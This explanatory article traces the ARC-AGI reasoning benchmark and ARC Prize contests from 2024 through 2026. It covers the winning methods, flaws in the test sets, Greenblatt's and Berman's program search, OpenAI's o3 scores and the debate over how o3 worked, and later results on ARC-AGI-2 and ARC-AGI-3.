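The clearest evidence comes from the paper that won first prize, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), by Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues. They trained two models of the same design on the same artificial puzzles. One wrote a Python program for the rule (induction), and the other predicted the output grid directly (transduction). On the public evaluation set, the induction model solved about 38% of tasks and the transduction model about 43%. A system that used both solved about 57%, because the two often solved different tasks.

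Programs did better on rules that required exact counting or several operations in a row, while direct prediction did better on visual rules that are hard to put into code, such as picking the shape that looks out of place or continuing a messy pattern.

The two methods also combine well because a computer can run each candidate program on the demonstration pairs and discard any that gets one wrong, while there is nothing to check a directly predicted grid against. So the combined system used a program's answer if one fit all the examples, and otherwise used direct prediction. Akyürek and colleagues gained in the same way, improving from 53% to 61.9% when they added a program-writing model. Barbadillo, who placed second among the eligible entries, combined a retrained LLM with icecuber's brute-force search from 2020.

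### Flaws in the private set

The organizers doubted how much the scores meant. They had used the same 100 private tasks since 2019, and ARC Prize estimated that contestants had submitted about 10,000 entries against them. Contestants couldn't see the tasks, but each entry received a score, so a team could keep whatever changes raised its score. Some of those changes would suit these 100 tasks without helping on others. For this reason, the organizers cut the daily limit from five entries to three during the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize's *community newsletter 2*.

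A hundred tasks is also a small sample. A program that can solve half of all such puzzles could easily score 45% or 55%, depending on which ones the set contained. The two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects is therefore weak evidence that either method was better.

A more basic problem was that many tasks were too easy for crude methods. Together, the brute-force entries from 2020 had solved 49% of the tasks, though the best single entry solved only 20%. The organizers concluded that much of the set carried little information about general intelligence.

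Pooling the 2024 entries in the same way gives 81%, four points short of the target. The pool counts a task as solved if any entry got it right, so methods that fit within the contest's compute limits could already solve most of the tasks between them. But a contestant who ran all the programs together might not have scored 81%, because the combined program would have had to pick the right answer from many wrong ones with only two tries.

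ARC Prize also suspected that the public, semi-private and private sets differed in difficulty for people. Scores on different sets may therefore not be comparable, including the 64% human average on public tasks and the ARChitects' 53.5% on private ones.

### The Grand Prize after 2024

Nobody won the Grand Prize for the original puzzles. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) replaced them with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, raised the Grand Prize to $700,000 and kept the target at 85%.

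The new rules dealt with several of the previous year's problems. Teams had to publish their code before they learned their final scores, so a leader could no longer see its result and then decide to keep its method secret. The leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set during the contest, and the organizers used the private set only once, at the end. ARC Prize said the computing allowance was double that of 2024 but valued it at about $50 an entry, five times the earlier $10.

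Scores on the new puzzles were much lower. ARC Prize (2025) reported that 1,455 teams had entered and that the best one reached 24%, at about 20 cents a task. The Grand Prize again went unclaimed. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that contest, the winning entry built on the ARChitects' test-time training.

In 2026 the organizers separated the Grand Prize from the 85% target. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, which judges would rate on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. Entries still had to run on Kaggle without internet access, and their code still had to be public.

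The results came out on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and shared the bonus, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and the research company Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize. Faisal says Chen received roughly $450,000 in total, which fits that report, since first place and the whole bonus together would have come to only $225,000.

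## Closed models outside the competition: GPT-4o programs and OpenAI's o3

ARC Prize opened the public leaderboard on 27 June 2024, just over two weeks after the contest began. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, many people, including the organizers, wanted to know how closed models would do. An entry could use the internet and any model, and spend up to $10,000, about 1,000 times the value of the computing an entry used on Kaggle. ARC Prize set aside $150,000 to help pay for checking new records.

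The organizers ran each leading entry on both the 400 public tasks and the 100 semi-private ones. Models might have seen the public tasks in training, so Chollet and colleagues treated a gap of more than 10 points between the two scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system suited the tasks it had seen better than new ones. These were the standings when the 2024 contest ended:

| System | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
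|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| A team from MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, using GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |

The last four rows are baselines. Each model got the same plain prompt and one attempt, so these scores show how well the models did without help, rather than the best they could do. Even o1-preview, a reasoning model, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only four points.

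Nearly every system did better on the public tasks, so the semi-private scores are the better guide. ARC Prize also ran icecuber's search program from 2020, which scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. It contains no language model that could have memorized answers from the internet, so memorization can't explain the gap. The organizers suspected that the public set was easier. The MIT and Cornell entry also broke the 10-point rule but kept its place.

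### Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o

Greenblatt began a few days before Patel recorded the podcast. Patel had been talking about ARC with one of Greenblatt's colleagues, who thought Greenblatt could beat the record with an LLM. It took him about six days. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the method:

1. **Describe the task in several ways.** GPT-4o received each grid as an image and as text. The text also listed which cells formed connected shapes and, where the grid kept its size, which cells changed.
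2. **Show it how to reason.** The prompt included worked examples, written by hand, that went from the grids to a rule and from the rule to Python code.
3. **Write about 5,000 programs.** Greenblatt's code ran each one on the demonstration pairs to see whether it produced the right outputs.
4. **Repair the best failures.** For the 12 most promising programs, GPT-4o saw what each had actually produced next to the correct grid, and tried to fix the code. This added about 3,000 programs.
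5. **Vote.** Among the programs that fit every pair, the three most common answers became the submission.

In the invented task where colored cells drop to the bottom, a program that moved every cell down only one row would leave the 7 in the second pair one row too high. The repair step would show GPT-4o this error, and GPT-4o could then change the rule.

Repair raised the share of tasks that Greenblatt's mixture of prompts solved from 37% to 50%. Doubling the number of programs added only about three percentage points each time. He estimated that without repair, his best prompt alone would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%.

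When ARC Prize checked his program, it scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. His own, higher figure came from a random 100 public tasks, with a standard error of about five points, and he had allowed three answers per test instead of the contest's two. With two answers he would have scored 48%, and chance could account for most of the remaining difference. Because the semi-private tasks were unpublished, the close match between the verified scores also supports his view that GPT-4o had not memorized the public ones.

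Chollet and colleagues later estimated that the same approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. Greenblatt's rate of improvement, three points per doubling, gives nearly the same result. Going from his 8,000 programs to 100 million takes between 13 and 14 doublings, which would add about 41 points to his 43. Greenblatt warned that such a trend can't continue forever, because it would eventually pass 100%. But if the organizers' estimate is right, GPT-4o could have reached the target with a larger search, which would have been too expensive.

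Greenblatt expected scale to solve ARC, as it had other benchmarks. He gave three top engineers a 70% chance of beating typical online workers for under $100 a puzzle if they had a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to retrain GPT-4o, including with reinforcement learning. He gave the same team a 35% chance of reaching 85%.

### Berman's evolving programs

Jeremy Berman, who ran a startup called Params, used a similar method but needed far fewer programs. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a first batch of Python functions, and Berman's code tested them on the demonstration pairs. The best ones became the starting point for new variants, and the cycle repeated. His code also kept some variety among the functions it selected, so that the search would not settle on an idea that was only partly right.

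Berman reached 53.6% with at most 500 functions per task, compared with Greenblatt's 8,000. Part of the improvement probably came from the model, because Claude scored 14% on the plain prompt, nearly three times GPT-4o's score. But testing and revising Claude's programs added almost 40 points.

The organizers had not expected the two rankings to end so close together. MindsAI had scored 55.5% on Kaggle with a thousandth of the other ranking's budget, and Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that massive computing might not be needed to beat ARC. However, Greenblatt and Berman used general-purpose models as they were, while the leading Kaggle teams had already trained theirs on ARC-like puzzles. The budgets didn't include that training, which may have made up for much of the difference in computing.

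In ARC Prize's announcement of the contest's winners on 6 December, Knoop wrote that progress toward AGI had been stalled in June but was "no longer stalled". He credited o1 and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, both of which he thought had gone beyond pure deep learning by adding ideas from program search. He called o1 the biggest leap in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. But o1 scored only 18% on ARC, compared with Claude's 14%, so his change of mind rested more on how he thought o1 worked than on its score.

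### o3's two scores

Two weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported how it did. The organizers ran the model at two levels of computing, which OpenAI chose:

| | Cheaper run | Expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on the semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
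| Score on the public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens used on the semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

A token is a word or piece of a word, and a sample is one complete attempt by the model.

Even the cheaper run beat Berman by 22 points. Its public score was well above the 64% that paid online workers had averaged on the same 400 tasks. Greenblatt had given roughly this result a 70% chance, although OpenAI was not limited to three engineers or $10 million.

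The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run and scored 11.8 points higher. Computing doubled about 7.4 times, so each doubling added roughly 1.6 points, around half of Greenblatt's rate. Gains become harder as fewer tasks remain, and the high-compute run cut the share of unsolved tasks about in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Even with the extra computing, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that ARC Prize considered straightforward for people.

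All the dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize revised them in March 2025, using the price of o1-pro, and again in December 2025, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, the cheaper semi-private run cost $2,680, which was within the leaderboard's limit. It would have exceeded the limit at any price above about $300 per million tokens. The organizers paid about $5 for a person to solve a task.

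OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. Other entrants had trained on those tasks too, but the organizers had no version of o3 without this training for comparison, so they could not tell how much the training had raised the score.

### Whether o3 was a new idea

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and saw it as proof of his position. He argued that earlier LLMs could only fetch and run stored programs, while o3 could combine them into a new program for the task. He wrote that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more compute.

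He said he could only guess how o3 worked, but suggested that it searched through many possible chains of thought, the written steps by which a model reasons, while a second model rated how promising they were. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. On this view, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 is a form of the deep-learning-guided search he had recommended.

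Chollet noted two differences between o3 and his own design. Greenblatt's Python programs could be run on the examples and rejected if they failed, but a model has to judge a plan written in ordinary language, and it may do so badly on unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labeled, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

A simpler competing explanation is that o3 may have been an LLM trained with more of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used on o1. Patel's optimistic friends had expected something like this within a couple of years, and it took six months.

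The token counts favor the simpler reading. Chollet cited the tens of millions of tokens per task as a sign that o3 was exploring an enormous number of paths and backtracking. But 5.7 billion tokens over 100 tasks and 1,024 samples is about 56,000 tokens per sample, and the cheaper run used about the same number per sample. The total is so large because o3 attempted each task 1,024 times. A single attempt of 56,000 tokens is long enough for a model to propose a rule, check it against the examples and start again, all in one stretch of text and without a second model. Later models visibly work this way. ARC Prize (2025) quotes a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution broke one of the puzzle's requirements and that it would look again. OpenAI could still have run some hidden search within each sample, and these counts would not show it.

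Chollet's remark about GPT-4 is also hard to reconcile with his own technical report, which estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with GPT-4o and enough computing. That would have cost several million dollars, far more than o3's expensive run. But Greenblatt had added a program search, so the computing did not go into a bigger LLM. Chollet's narrower claim therefore still holds: training larger models on more data, as companies had done from 2019 to 2023, had not come close to these scores.

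The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a new idea. Both sides could accept that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning led to the improvement. They had disagreed about how hard these would be to add, and how quickly OpenAI added them is evidence for the optimists' view.

### Why 87.5% won no prize

o3 did not qualify for the Grand Prize, because it was a closed model that ran on OpenAI's servers, and ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private set, after the contest had ended. The expensive run also used an estimated $456,000 of computing, against about $10 for a Kaggle entry.

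OpenAI's o3 took first place on the public leaderboard, which had no prizes, with its 75.7% score. Its 87.5% score did not count as a record there because ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

Greenblatt's prediction market on Manifold, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a similar outcome. It applied a cost limit of roughly $10,000. The cheaper o3 run scored 82.8% on the public tasks. The expensive one scored 91.5%, but at an estimated $760,000, so the market resolved NO for 2024. That was correct on a strict reading of the question, although a trader who expected AI to reach 85% regardless of cost would also have been right.

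### Scores since o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The public version was thus much weaker at these puzzles than the December headlines suggested. Its lower scores do not show that the earlier ones were wrong, because the model had changed.

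The released o3 did not score above 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at either setting. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new set, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score above 95%. He argued that AGI would arrive only when people could no longer invent tasks that were easy for them and hard for AI.

The gap on ARC-AGI-2 narrowed quickly. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and the company Poetiq raised that to 54%, at about $30 a task, with software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, the same basic idea as Greenblatt's repair step. A year later, the best offline contest entry reached 91.25%, and Faisal describes ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. ARC Prize had written in December 2024 that ARC-AGI-1 was "now saturating".

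Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, the model used "green" for the digit 3 and "magenta" for the digit 6. ARC websites use those colors, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The organizers concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and that a private test set offers less protection when its tasks closely resemble public ones. They could not say how much this had raised the scores, but they still thought the newer models had some real ability to adapt.

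ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, drops the fixed examples. A system plays simple games on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. To score 100%, it must finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record.

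The low July scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes each move to the model and keeps its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games.

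In September, ARC Prize began reporting two scores. Under its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Under a "provider adapter", it also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the first large jump, and Faisal gives the December results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
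| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard harness in December, at 81.2%. That harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter gives a better comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

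These results revived the argument over o3. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but added that little was known about how the system worked or how robust the ability was. The rules show that Astra used symbols, but it could have learned to write them through reinforcement learning, without engineers building in a separate symbolic system. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.
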